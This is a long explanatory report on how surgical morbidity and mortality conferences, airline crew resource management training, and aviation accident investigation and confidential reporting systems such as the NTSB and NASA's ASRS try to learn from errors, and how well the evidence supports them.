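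The second version takes more preparation and can also go wrong. If the resident did misjudge the case, a moderator who is too anxious to avoid blame may never let anyone tell him so. Slater and colleagues complain that conferences often discuss handovers and drug administration but ignore biases in how doctors reason. De Vos and colleagues, citing many studies, report the opposite complaint, that the meetings dwell on individuals. One children's surgery service restructured its conference to look for wider causes and still attributed 79% of failures to individuals, down from nearly all of them.

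### What surgeons forgive

The surgeon in the traditional meeting took responsibility for a phone call he didn't answer. The sociologist Charles Bosk thought such admissions were central to how surgeons train their successors. He spent about eighteen months with the surgeons of an American teaching hospital and described what he saw in *Forgive and Remember* (1979).

Bosk found that the senior surgeons cared less about how much harm an error had done than about what it showed about the person who made it. They expected some technical errors, such as a poorly tied knot, and some judgement errors, which are wrong choices of treatment, from people who were still learning. They forgave a resident who reported the error at once and didn't keep repeating it. They were much less forgiving of what Bosk called a normative error, which is a breach of duty. A resident who falsely said he had examined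 a patient might do no harm, but his seniors could no longer trust anything he told them. They dealt with such failings mostly outside the conference, and the resident might lose his chance of a career in surgery.

At the conference, the senior surgeon publicly accepted blame, often for something a junior had done. De Vos and colleagues quote Bosk's phrase for this, "putting on the hair shirt of professional responsibility". Residents learned from it that even eminent surgeons make mistakes and may survive admitting them, and that the senior surgeon held himself responsible for everything that happened to his patients. Bosk noticed that the ritual also protected the senior surgeon, because after such full self-criticism his colleagues had little to add.

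Like a just culture, this separates honest error from misconduct, but the senior surgeons decided which was which, largely by judging character. The resident in the invented case could have looked negligent to them because he treated a sick patient without going to see her. They would see him quite differently once they learned that he was in the middle of an emergency operation at the time.

### What observers and registries found

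Senior surgeons do not always set the example that Bosk described. For *Discussion of Medical Errors in Morbidity and Mortality Conferences* (Pierluissi et al., 2003), trained physicians observed conferences at four American teaching hospitals and recorded 232 cases in surgery and 100 in internal medicine. An error had harmed the patient in 42% of the surgical cases and 18% of the internal medicine cases. Surgeons discussed these errors as errors 77% of the time, compared with 48% in internal medicine. But the people leading the conferences in both specialties seldom used explicit words such as "mistake" or mentioned errors of their own.

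Many complications never reach the meeting at all. Researchers at Massachusetts General, Codman's old hospital, compared its surgical conference with a national registry that tracks patients for 30 days after an operation. Slater and colleagues report the results:

| | Conference | Registry |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Complications | 6.4% | 28.9% |

The researchers suggested that the gap arose because surgeons left out problems that were not mainly surgical, patients moved between doctors until nobody felt responsible for them, and some staff feared punishment. The registry also misses patients whom the surgeons admit but do not operate on. A children's surgery service that made the same comparison found no difference in deaths. Still, a department that wants to know which complications are common should not rely on the cases its members volunteer.

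Even when a case reaches the meeting, the explanation of its cause is often poor. Slater and colleagues cite a study by Bal and colleagues that found shortcomings in the explanation in 91% of cases. Fewer than 10% used a structured method to analyse the error.

How surgeons explain a complication also depends on the format of the review. Samost-Williams and colleagues describe a hospital that adopted a structured format and started asking whether each diagnosis and treatment had been timely and appropriate. The share of complications that participants judged avoidable rose from 23% to 54%, and the share they traced to decisions made before the operation rose from 7% to 26%. Care had presumably not worsened that much. Participants may have found errors they would have missed with the old questions, or the new questions may have encouraged them to judge in hindsight, and the figures cannot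 show which. Another study, listed in the review *At the Crossroad with Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, found that doctors assessing cases for a surgical conference disagreed so much that the researchers doubted that peer review was reliable.

### Do better formats help?

Published advice on what makes a good conference is fairly consistent. In *Defining a high-quality and effective morbidity and mortality conference*, Beaulieu-Jones, Wilson and Howard (2023) reviewed fewer than 60 studies, most of average quality. They recommend formal preparation, a balance between presentation and discussion, proper channels for education and improvement, and an emphasis on safety culture. De Vos and colleagues give similar advice and add that a meeting should lead to more than telling people to be more careful. In their own department in Leiden, which used to review only complications, surgical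 teams now meet each week to go through every patient who has left hospital and every operation planned for the following week, so they also see how often things go well.

Agreement on good practice does not show that the practice works. Steel, Janda and colleagues (2024) screened 824 studies for *Systematic review of Morbidity and Mortality meeting standardisation* to find out whether standard formats help, and only 16 qualified. Thirteen of the 16 used surveys of people who ran or attended the meetings. These people can judge whether a meeting felt useful, but they have little way of knowing whether it prevented later deaths.

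In *Improving the quality of surgical morbidity and mortality conference*, Dermody, Thorne and Morrison (2025) gave presenters in the University of Michigan's ear, nose and throat department an eight-slide template, with ten minutes to present and five for discussion. Attendees rated the presentations on a five-point scale, giving 127 responses from the three conferences before the change and 61 from the three after it. The score for explaining why the case was chosen rose from 3.55 to 3.92, while the score for identifying corrective actions rose only from 3.61 to 3.80, the smallest effect of the eight scores. The results are promising, but the survey received about half as many responses after the change, and people who liked the template may have been more likely to reply.

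The most persuasive evidence in the Michigan study is a single case. A patient did not receive the treatment a doctor had ordered to prevent blood clots, because the computer system dropped the order when patients moved from the surgical recovery area to a ward. Residents had known about the fault for years and had found ways around it. After the case was discussed at the conference, the hospital corrected the software for all its patients within two weeks. This was a strong corrective action because residents no longer have to remember the workaround.

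The residents' silence about the fault is a reason to invite more people to the conference. Surgeons often hold it among themselves, although nurses and anaesthetists were in the room when things went wrong and may train with them as a team. Samost-Williams and colleagues searched for studies of conferences that brought several professions or specialties together around an operation. Only seven of 779 studies qualified, and none had a control group. One hospital's conference led to 23 improvement projects in 21 months, 15 of which were completed. In a survey of 353 American children's surgeons, 55% of those whose conference included other departments thought it effective, compared with 47% of the rest. The difference is small, and only 38% of the surgeons invited had answered. Outsiders can also make people more guarded, so de Vos and colleagues suggest that a team new to this might discuss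 the case in a smaller group first.

Later work has not filled the gap. *Learning from orthopaedic complications and adverse events in a district general hospital* (2026) describes British review meetings as often unstructured or disorganised. It says there was no known published work on what the country's orthopaedic departments had learned from their meetings. In Peru, surgeons wrote a standard toolkit for the conferences and sent it to ten hospitals in 2016. According to *Standardization of Trauma, General Surgical Morbidity and Mortality Conferences*, surgeons surveyed three years later were more likely to mention improving the system as an aim of the conference, but reported lower attendance.

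### Do the conferences reduce deaths?

Nobody knows whether weekly meetings to review deaths and complications reduce deaths. Steel and colleagues left out studies that measured clinical outcomes, so they cannot answer the question. De Vos and colleagues explain that it is hard to answer because death rates also change with new techniques, new staff and sicker patients. Researchers have found no way to separate the effect of the meetings from these other factors.

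A few studies do report better outcomes. In one, four hospitals and clinics analysed errors in a standard way and sent surgeons report cards, and deaths fell by 40%. But Slater and colleagues point out that the study had no comparison from before the programme. The programme also restricted or withdrew the operating rights of 3% of the surgeons, which might have lowered the death rate regardless of what anyone learned at the conference. A colorectal department that used its conference to plan changes and then check them had significantly fewer leaks from bowel joins. A heart surgery unit that started monthly conferences with nurses and cardiologists rose from one star to three in a national rating, but the conferences were only one part of a wider improvement project. These results are encouraging, especially those from the colorectal department, which checked whether its changes had worked.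 But they come from hospitals that chose to publish, and a hospital whose new conference achieved nothing would have had less reason to do so.

Defenders of the conference can reply that death rates are the wrong test. Surgeons also hold it to teach residents and show them what the profession expects of them. De Vos and colleagues cite observers who saw senior staff teach by example how to live with uncertainty and how to cope after a patient is harmed. A department might reasonably want those things even if the conference didn't lower its death rate.

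This is a good reply, and part of it is easier to test than an effect on deaths. When one surgical department adopted a standard format with more discussion, everyone who was there to learn scored better on multiple-choice questions about the cases, though they may have tried harder because they knew researchers were watching. But teaching can conflict with improving care. Several of the studies Steel and colleagues reviewed reported this tension, and one group of researchers suspected that an emphasis on teaching discourages record-keeping. For example, a rare and puzzling complication may make the best lesson for residents, even though a routine problem, such as a computer system losing an order every week, does more harm.

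## What is crew resource management, and does it work?

Crew resource management (CRM) training is meant to get a crew to catch its own mistakes while it can still correct them, whereas a review after a crash can only help later crews. One accident that shaped this training happened near Portland, Oregon, on 28 December 1978, when a United Airlines crew worked on a landing-gear fault until the aircraft ran out of fuel.

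### What the crew of Flight 173 said

As a United Airlines DC-8 lowered its landing gear on approach to Portland, Oregon, the crew felt a thump and the aircraft swung to the right. The lights confirming that the main wheels were locked did not come on, so the captain broke off the approach and circled at 5,000 feet. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its accident report, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), that a corroded part had let one leg drop too fast, which disabled the switch for its light. The wheels were down. The flight engineer, the third member of the cockpit crew, confirmed this by checking indicators on the wings, and the airline's maintenance staff agreed by radio that the crew had done all it could. The NTSB thought that the aircraft could have landed safely within 30 to 40 minutes of the fault, but the captain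 wanted the cabin crew to prepare the passengers first and set no deadline.

The aircraft was burning about 220 pounds of fuel a minute. AVweb's *Close-Up*, a reprint of the report, gives the times of the crew's remarks about fuel. At 17:46 the first officer asked how much they had, and the engineer answered 5,000 pounds. Two minutes later the first officer asked the captain and got the same answer. At 17:50 the captain asked for landing figures based on another fifteen minutes in the air. The first officer repeated "Fifteen minutes?", and the engineer said that this would "really run us low on fuel here". The captain then had the engineer tell the company that they would land with about 4,000 pounds. This was impossible because they had about 5,000 pounds and would burn at least 3,000 by the planned landing time.

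At 17:57 the captain sent the engineer to check on the cabin. Back in the cockpit at 18:02, the engineer reported "about three on the fuel and that's it". The captain said "Okay", then explained which pumps to switch off if the gear collapsed on landing. They were about five miles from the airport and flying away from it. Four minutes later the first officer said that they were going to lose an engine, and the captain had to ask why twice before he got the answer, "Fuel." The first officer did not tell him directly to land the aircraft until after that engine had stopped. It crashed in a suburb at about 18:15, and ten of the 189 people on board died.

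At 18:02 the engineer accurately reported that 3,000 pounds of fuel remained. At the rate they were burning it, that would last less than fourteen minutes, but nobody on the recording worked that out aloud.

The NTSB found that the two junior officers had either failed to grasp how critical the fuel was or failed to get their concern across. It also noted that the captain had not assigned anyone to monitor the fuel. It called the first officer's remarks "subtle comments" and recommended that airlines teach assertiveness to all cockpit and cabin crew, but assertiveness would not have been enough if the officers, like the captain, had not worked out how long the fuel would last.

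### From charm school to error management

In 1979 the US space agency, NASA, held a workshop for airlines on how crews used the people and information available to them. NASA researchers reported that the human errors behind most crashes were failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. In NASA's *Airline Crew Training*, a United training coordinator recalls that airlines had until then taught the physical skills of flying and almost nothing about teamwork, although most accidents happened to aircraft that could still fly. Many pilots had also come from the armed forces. They brought with them a reluctance to question orders, according to *Medical Teamwork and Patient Safety*, a review for the US government's healthcare research agency, AHRQ.

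United started the first comprehensive American programme in 1981. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes how the airline modelled it on a management course for corporations. Pilots diagnosed their own leadership styles in an intensive seminar. Many early courses used games unrelated to flying, such as the popular "Lost on the Moon", in which players ranked the supplies they would need to survive. The courses aimed to make captains less authoritarian and junior crew more assertive, but seldom spelled out what either should do in a cockpit. Most pilots accepted the training, but some denounced it as "charm school" or an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

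Helmreich and colleagues sort later CRM training into generations. After a second NASA workshop in 1986, courses shifted their focus from the individual's personality to the crew as a group, and taught more practical skills such as how to brief a flight and keep track of a changing situation. Pilots liked these courses better, though some still complained of "psycho-babble". In the early 1990s airlines added modules on cockpit automation and extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and mechanics. Meanwhile the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, offered airlines more freedom in how they trained pilots if they built CRM into the technical training. Several airlines also added CRM steps to their checklists.

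By then the training had spread widely, and the researchers worried that people had forgotten what it was for. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it made them work together better, with no mention of errors. Surveys several years after the first course showed that pilots' acceptance of its basic ideas had declined, even where they had taken refresher courses. Every airline also had a few pilots who rejected the training, known to their colleagues by names such as "Cowboys" and "Drongos". American courses did worst abroad, because telling a first officer to challenge the captain had little effect in countries where questioning a superior shows disrespect.

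Helmreich and colleagues therefore based a fifth generation on the claim that everyone makes errors, which they thought no pilot could easily deny. A crew can try to avoid an error, trap it before it takes effect, or limit the consequences. For example, a pilot might enter the wrong point on the route into the flight computer, which would steer the aircraft towards a mountain. If the crew has briefed the approach carefully, the pilot will probably enter the right point. If the pilot still enters the wrong one, a colleague who checks the entry before the computer acts on it can trap the mistake. If both miss it, a crew that keeps comparing its position with the plan can still turn away in time. For this to work, the airline needs a just culture.

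The researchers made the proposal themselves and admitted that nobody had yet tested its effect, but it has lasted. In *Whither CRM?*, Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026) describe a sixth generation, under way since the early 2000s, in which crews also learn to anticipate threats from outside the cockpit. They think the changes were more gradual and piecemeal than a list of generations suggests.

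### Finding the words

Graded assertiveness is a way of raising a concern in steps, each harder to misunderstand than the one before. Courses word the steps differently. On Flight 173, the engineer might have used them like this at 18:02:

| Step | Possible words |
|---|---|
| Ask | "How much longer do you want to hold?" |
| State the concern | "We have less than fourteen minutes of fuel, and that worries me." |
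| Propose an action | "I think we should turn for the runway now and finish the cabin on the way in." |
| Insist | "Captain, turn now, or the engines will stop before we get there." |

Starting with a question takes little courage, and it lets a captain who has merely overlooked something correct it without embarrassment. But the speaker has to move up a step when nothing changes. The engineer's remark at 17:50 was already at the second step. When the captain kept to his plan, neither officer went further until an engine was failing, sixteen minutes later.

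The second step in the table also gives the captain a number he can act on. When he was told "three thousand pounds", he had to do the arithmetic himself while thinking about the landing gear.

### The simulated flight and the debrief

Pilots practise these skills in line-oriented flight training (LOFT). A full crew flies a complete trip in real time in a realistic simulator, and the instructor introduces an emergency that nobody can handle alone. The crew usually makes mistakes. A camera records the flight, and the crew and instructor review the recording afterwards. United's training coordinator told NASA that this self-critique was among the most valuable parts of CRM because pilots saw themselves as their colleagues saw them.

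The FAA advised instructors to help crews analyse their own performance rather than lecture them. To find out whether instructors did this, Dismukes, McDonnell and Jobe, in *Facilitating LOFT Debriefings*, recorded and transcribed 36 debriefs at five large American airlines in 1994 and 1995. Instructors spoke 61% of the words in debriefs of two-person crews and 49% in debriefs of three-person crews. They asked almost one question a minute, but the answers were short. After a pilot spoke, the instructor was the next to speak four times out of five, so the pilots hardly talked to each other.

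The crews did little analysis. A third of their words described what they had done, about 6% dealt with what had gone badly and about 5% with how to improve. They also had little time. The average debrief lasted 31 minutes, and video, when instructors used it, typically took up about a third of that. Before the debrief, most crews had gone back into the simulator for about two hours of other exercises, and several pilots said they had trouble remembering the flight they were supposed to discuss.

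A rater scored each instructor and each crew on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant adequate. Instructors averaged 3.0 with two-person crews and 4.0 with three-person crews. They scored lowest, about 2, for explaining at the start how the debrief would work and what they expected of the crew, although this takes only a minute. Instructors also commonly gave their verdict before asking the pilots for theirs, and answered their own questions when nobody replied at once. The researchers recommend waiting at least three seconds for a reply.

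When instructors facilitated well, crews participated more and analysed their flying in more depth. Differences in instructors' skill statistically accounted for nearly half the variation in how well crews did in the debrief. Dismukes and colleagues conclude that facilitation works, which is plausible. But the same person scored both the instructor and the crew from the same tape, and a thoughtful crew can make an instructor look skilful. No one checked whether crews who had better debriefs flew better afterwards.

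Some specialists had hoped crews would run the debrief themselves, but only one instructor let a crew try. That crew took part more than most, but it needed a lot of help because nobody had taught it how to hold a debrief. Instructors also tended to keep the session short when a crew had flown well, since they saw less to talk about. The researchers thought this was a missed opportunity, because a crew that works out why a flight went well may be able to repeat that performance on a harder day.

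### What the evaluations measured

Researchers usually judge training at four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behave differently at work, and whether the organisation gets the result it wanted, which here means fewer accidents. Salas, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Does crew resource management training work?*, used these levels to sort 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees generally liked the courses. Results for learning and behaviour were mixed, both between and within industries, and the evidence did not show whether the training had made anyone safer. A 2001 review had reached the same conclusion about safety.

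All US Navy aviators take CRM training every year. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) analysed 51,570 survey answers and found that about 83% agreed that their unit's CRM programme was improving safety and performance. That was no higher than the rate for the survey as a whole, in which about 85% of answers were equally favourable.

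On a short test they had not prepared for, aviators got 73% of the questions right, but nearly half chose the wrong answer on situation awareness and nearly half on decision-making. In a third questionnaire, they favoured open communication and juniors speaking up. They also accepted that stress makes other people less effective in an emergency, but tended to think that they themselves performed as well as ever. This evaluation did not include observations of their behaviour in the air, although five earlier naval studies had found better teamwork immediately after the training.

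O'Connor and colleagues looked at 238 serious mishaps to fighters and helicopters between 1997 and 2007. Investigators had found at least one CRM failure in 69% of them, compared with 56% in an earlier study of 1990 to 1996. The researchers simulated how much the yearly totals would vary by chance if the underlying rate never changed, and the real totals varied no more than that. They found no evidence that CRM had affected the mishap rate.

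The Navy had introduced CRM in the late 1980s, so everyone in the data had already had the training, and there was no untrained group to compare them with. The flat mishap rate is therefore not evidence that the training failed. The rate would have been just as flat if the training had prevented a third of all mishaps in every one of those years. O'Connor and colleagues acknowledge the missing comparison and add that the aircraft changed during the period and that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq changed the flying.

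### Why accident rates cannot settle it

Airline crashes are also so rare that Helmreich and colleagues think nobody will ever be able to draw strong conclusions about CRM from the accident rate. Suppose an airline flies half a million flights a year and has an average of one serious accident per million flights, so it expects five in ten years. It then introduces training that halves the risk, and expects two or three in the next ten. Chance alone would give an airline with no new training two accidents or fewer in about one decade out of eight. Even if the training did halve the risk, the airline would still have five or more in about one decade out of nine. After twenty years of records, its managers could easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the training worked.

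Combining data from many airlines would provide more accidents to count, but airlines teach different courses, and aircraft and air traffic control also change over time. Near misses are far more common than accidents, but pilots report them voluntarily, so a rise in reports may only mean that pilots are more willing to file them.

Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. According to Helmreich and colleagues, the best comes from observers who ride along on ordinary flights, where the crew is not taking a test. These observers found that CRM changed behaviour in the intended direction when it included simulator flights and regular refreshers. AHRQ argues that although one can dispute each piece of evidence, together they suggest that CRM makes flying safer. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that crews use what they learned in the simulator on ordinary flights, and often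 they don't. Observers also found that a significant share of pilots ignored what CRM had taught them about automation, such as to fly by hand when they were too busy to reprogram the computer.

Twenty years after the review by Salas and colleagues, the effect on safety is still unknown. Pollitt and colleagues, who include working airline captains and CRM trainers, found few recent evaluations, though they did not search systematically. They are more worried about how airlines now deliver the training. Critics they cite describe it as a "checkbox" exercise, often a recycled slide presentation or an online course that each pilot takes alone. Regulators have tended to add topics after accidents without saying much about what to teach. The changes in behaviour reported in older studies came from programmes in which crews practised together and then talked about it, which pilots can't do in a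 course they take alone.

### Team training in operating theatres

Surgical deaths are much more common than air crashes, so hospitals can test the effect of team training on deaths more easily than airlines can. The US veterans' hospitals tried a version of CRM in which staff learned to challenge one another when they saw a risk. Infection Control Today reports that they also learned to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debrief after it. The programme's leaders interviewed each hospital's team every three months for a year to check its progress.

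The hospitals took the training at different times, which allowed Neily, Mills and colleagues, in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (2010), to compare those that had finished it with those still waiting. They used records of 182,409 operations from 2006 to 2008, according to Cardiovascular Business. AHRQ PSNet gives the main result:

| | Hospitals | Fall in yearly surgical death rate |
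|---|---|---|
| Trained | 74 | 18% |
| Not yet trained | 34 | 7% |

Deaths also fell at hospitals where nobody had taken the course (second row), so looking only at the trained hospitals would have made the whole 18% drop seem due to the training.

The difference between the two groups is still large, and it is better evidence than anything available from aviation. But the researchers did not randomly choose which hospitals were trained first. The medical writer Catharine Paddock notes that the hospitals most in need of training may have received it first. If so, some of them may have just had an unusually bad year and would probably have improved the next year anyway. She also reports the researchers' caution that veterans may not be typical of surgical patients elsewhere.

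*Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity* (Young-Xu, Neily and Mills, 2011) found that complications also fell. This makes the result for deaths more believable, but the new finding comes from the same programme and has the same weakness. The hospitals also introduced the briefings, the debriefs and the habit of challenging colleagues all at once, so neither study shows how much good the debrief would do on its own.

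## How does aviation investigate accidents and near misses?

Investigations like the one into the Portland crash contributed a good deal to crew resource management. But investigators have few crashes to study. Drawing on his experience running NASA's reporting system, Reynard adds in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the pilots are often dead, and that survivors may face ruinous legal consequences if they admit a mistake.

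Aviation therefore also collects confidential reports from people who nearly had an accident, and airlines analyse recordings of ordinary flights. Pilots can explain their thinking in a report, but only if they noticed the mistake and chose to write about it. Recordings also show mistakes that nobody noticed, but not why they happened. Accident investigators can examine events in much more depth than either method allows, but they usually do so after people have died.

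### Investigating to prevent the next accident

The international rules for investigations are in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the civil aviation treaty administered by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022) quotes the central rule that an investigation's "sole objective" is to prevent accidents and incidents, not "to apportion blame or liability". Countries can still prosecute people and courts can still award damages, but ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) requires countries to keep those proceedings separate from the investigation.

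The country where the accident happened appoints an investigator-in-charge and notifies the other countries entitled to take part, such as the one where the manufacturer assembled the aircraft. A country whose citizens died can send an expert to visit the site and see the facts the investigators release. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart from the airlines' trade association, investigators have 30 days to produce a preliminary report of the facts and 12 months to publish a final report. If they need longer, they publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

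### From wreckage to probable cause

In the United States, the NTSB investigates aviation accidents. The FAA writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so its own decisions may have contributed to a crash. Airways' *How NTSB Aviation Accident Investigations Work* gives this as the reason Congress separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation in 1974. People who want a similar body for AI incidents often want it to have the same independence.

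The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*. After a major accident it sends a "Go Team" to the site. According to its *Aviation Investigation Manual*, such an investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen organisations. They work in groups that examine the wreckage, collect maintenance records and interview witnesses. Each group's chairman writes a report containing only facts, which goes into a public file called the docket.

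NTSB staff then analyse the facts and draft the final report, with a "probable cause" and recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident. In major cases the draft goes to the Board's five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They debate it in public and vote on the cause, sometimes disagreeing. The NTSB tries to finish within 12 to 24 months, so a case that meets this target can still miss the twelve-month deadline in Annex 13.

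### Companies that help investigate their own accidents

Many of the specialists come from the companies whose products or staff were involved in the accident. The NTSB has only about 400 employees, and the people who know most about an engine usually work for its manufacturer. The NTSB therefore invites airlines, manufacturers and other organisations with useful expertise to join the fact-finding, an arrangement it calls the party system. The FAA joins automatically, by law.

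The parties with the most to lose in court help to find the cause, which is an obvious objection to the arrangement. Salon (1999) reported that many people considered this the NTSB's glaring weakness, and that the agency's chairman had commissioned a study from the research institute RAND. That study, *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000), concluded that the arrangement worked well under most circumstances but had inherent conflicts of interest, which could damage an investigation or people's trust in it. One defence is that the parties' interests also conflict with one another, so if an airline wrongly blames the engine, the engine's maker has a strong reason to object.

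The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *The Party System* explains that a party to an investigation can't send lawyers, and that its representatives report to the NTSB. They check the factual reports but take no part in the analysis. A party may propose its own version of the cause, but the proposal goes into the public docket. If a company reviews its own procedures because of the accident, the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires it to give the NTSB the findings. The NTSB can expel a party that withholds information.

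These rules are better at limiting a manufacturer's influence on the analysis than at ensuring that investigators get all the evidence. NTSB staff can ignore a manufacturer's theory, but if the manufacturer's engineers don't mention an unfavorable test result, the staff may never know to ask for it.

The NTSB also depends on the companies it may need to punish. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing 737 Max 9 at Portland. That June, a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished information from the investigation and opinions about the cause, although the company had agreed in writing not to. The NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) also criticizes Boeing for portraying the investigation as a search for the individual who had worked on the door plug. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to the information it was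 gathering and barred the company from questioning others at the public hearing. But it kept Boeing as a party to the investigation, and ABC News' *US sanctions Boeing for sharing information about 737 Max 9 investigation* suggests this was possibly because it needed the expertise of Boeing's employees.

### What a court may use

Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a case in which a judge threw out the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it. The ban doesn't cover the investigators' separate factual reports, so a victim's lawyer can use the facts but has to prove the cause independently. Cockpit recordings have extra protection. A court can order the release of an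 unpublished part only if a party needs it for a fair trial, and must limit its use to the case.

Hospitals' peer-review privilege also protects opinions and leaves the facts available. But hospitals keep the discussion secret, whereas the NTSB publishes its conclusions. Other airlines can therefore learn from an accident, while the victims' lawyers can't use the conclusions as evidence in court. Witnesses still have some reason to stay silent, since the facts alone can be damaging.

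### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, high winds stopped landings at Washington National Airport, and the crew of TWA Flight 514 diverted to Dulles. The NTSB's *CFIT, Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, N54328, Berryville, Virginia* (1974) describes what happened next. (CFIT stands for controlled flight into terrain, when a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.) At 11:04 the controller cleared the Boeing 727 for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The aircraft was at 7,000 feet, 44 nautical miles from the airport. The captain said, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," and the first officer began the descent.

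That altitude was safe only after Round Hill, a point much closer to the airport. The approach chart showed this on its map, but its side view started nearer the runway and left out Round Hill. About three minutes later, the captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet on one route to Round Hill. He called it a "dumb sheet", discussed it with his crew and decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower. At 11:09 the aircraft hit Mount Weather, about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

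The crew believed the controller would not clear them for the approach until they could descend safely. The controller knew about the high ground but believed the crew were responsible for avoiding it. His handbook required him to give an altitude limit only to a "radar arrival". It didn't define that term, and the FAA said this flight was not a radar arrival. Half an hour earlier, another captain had received the same clearance, asked for the minimum altitude at his position, and landed safely.

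The NTSB blamed the crew's decision to descend, but attributed that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures. It also found that the FAA had known about the confusion for several years and failed to resolve it in time. Two Board members dissented.

About six weeks before the crash, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, narrowly missed the mountain and landed. They realised how low they had been only when they looked at the chart again. The crew reported the incident through an anonymous programme that United had started that January.

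In response to the report, United's representative contacted the Dulles tower and understood that controllers would in future give this clearance closer to the airport and, when they had time, follow the flights on radar. United also asked several of its pilots to interpret the chart, and they all read it correctly. It decided it didn't need to recommend anything to the FAA. It sent its own crews a notice warning them not to descend without checking the other minimum altitudes, but TWA's crews never saw it.

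The test with the chart was probably misleading, because a pilot whose employer asks about a chart after an incident has time to study it and good reason to suspect a trick question. The crew of Flight 514 were reading theirs in turbulence, after a controller had apparently told them they could descend.

### The reporting system that NASA runs

Witnesses told the NTSB that people did not report hazards because they feared punishment. The FAA started a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised not to use the reports against those who sent them. But pilots mistrusted the programme because the FAA could take away their licences. Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* describes about a year of effort "without result". The FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to take over, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976.

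The FAA's current rules, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), allow anyone to report a hazard to NASA, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst can use to ask the reporter questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people involved. The exceptions are reports about accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on with the names included.

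The reporter gets two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to punish anyone. But it may learn about the same mistake from someone else, such as a controller. In that case, a pilot who reported to NASA in time can use the returned strip as proof and may escape the penalty. The pilot must have sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it. What happens next depends on the case:

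| What the pilot reported in time | What happens |
|---|---|
| An unintended violation, with no other in the past five years | The FAA may record a violation, but imposes no fine or suspension |
| A deliberate violation, a lack of competence, or a second violation in five years | The FAA may punish the pilot, but must prove the case without the report |
| An accident | NASA sends the report, with names, to the NTSB and the FAA |
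| A crime | NASA sends the report, with names, to the Justice Department and the FAA |

A separate programme covers penalties for air traffic controllers. The FAA narrowed the original waiver of penalties in 1979, after a dispute over whether people who filed reports needed a waiver at all. Reynard thinks a reporting system could succeed without the waiver, but not without the promise to keep reports out of enforcement cases. According to the FAA, nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

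NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to its newsletter for the reporting system's fiftieth anniversary, NASA (2026). In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots, 266 from controllers and 260 from mechanics. If a report suggests a serious hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, without revealing who reported it. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026.

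According to the newsletter, the reports contributed to several changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented. The totals also don't show how common a hazard is. NASA's paper *ASRS* warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, although people sometimes treat them as one. The United crew, for example, would not have known they had anything to report if they hadn't looked at their chart again after landing.

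### Recordings of ordinary flights

Airlines can find some of these unnoticed mistakes in the data that aircraft record on every flight. US airlines call this flight operational quality assurance (FOQA). Software searches the recordings for flights that went outside set limits, for example by approaching the runway too fast, and analysts look for patterns. If many crews come in too fast at one airport, the cause may be the approach procedure. A similar program that compared altitude with position could have picked out the United flight even if its crew had never realised their mistake, though it could not have shown that they thought the clearance allowed them to descend.

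An airline needs to hear from the crew to find out why something went wrong. Many airlines run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the FAA and the pilots' union. Pilots report mistakes to their own company, and the FAA gives them limited immunity. The airline can quickly change its own training or procedures, but it may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad. If it doesn't share what it learns, other airlines remain uninformed, as TWA was in 1974. NASA's paper found that most of these programmes supported sharing their reports with the national system.

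The number of reports is hard to interpret here too. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports about 1,458 events, fewer than the year before. The foundation sees the fall as a sign that safety measures are working, but plans to check whether people are tired of reporting.

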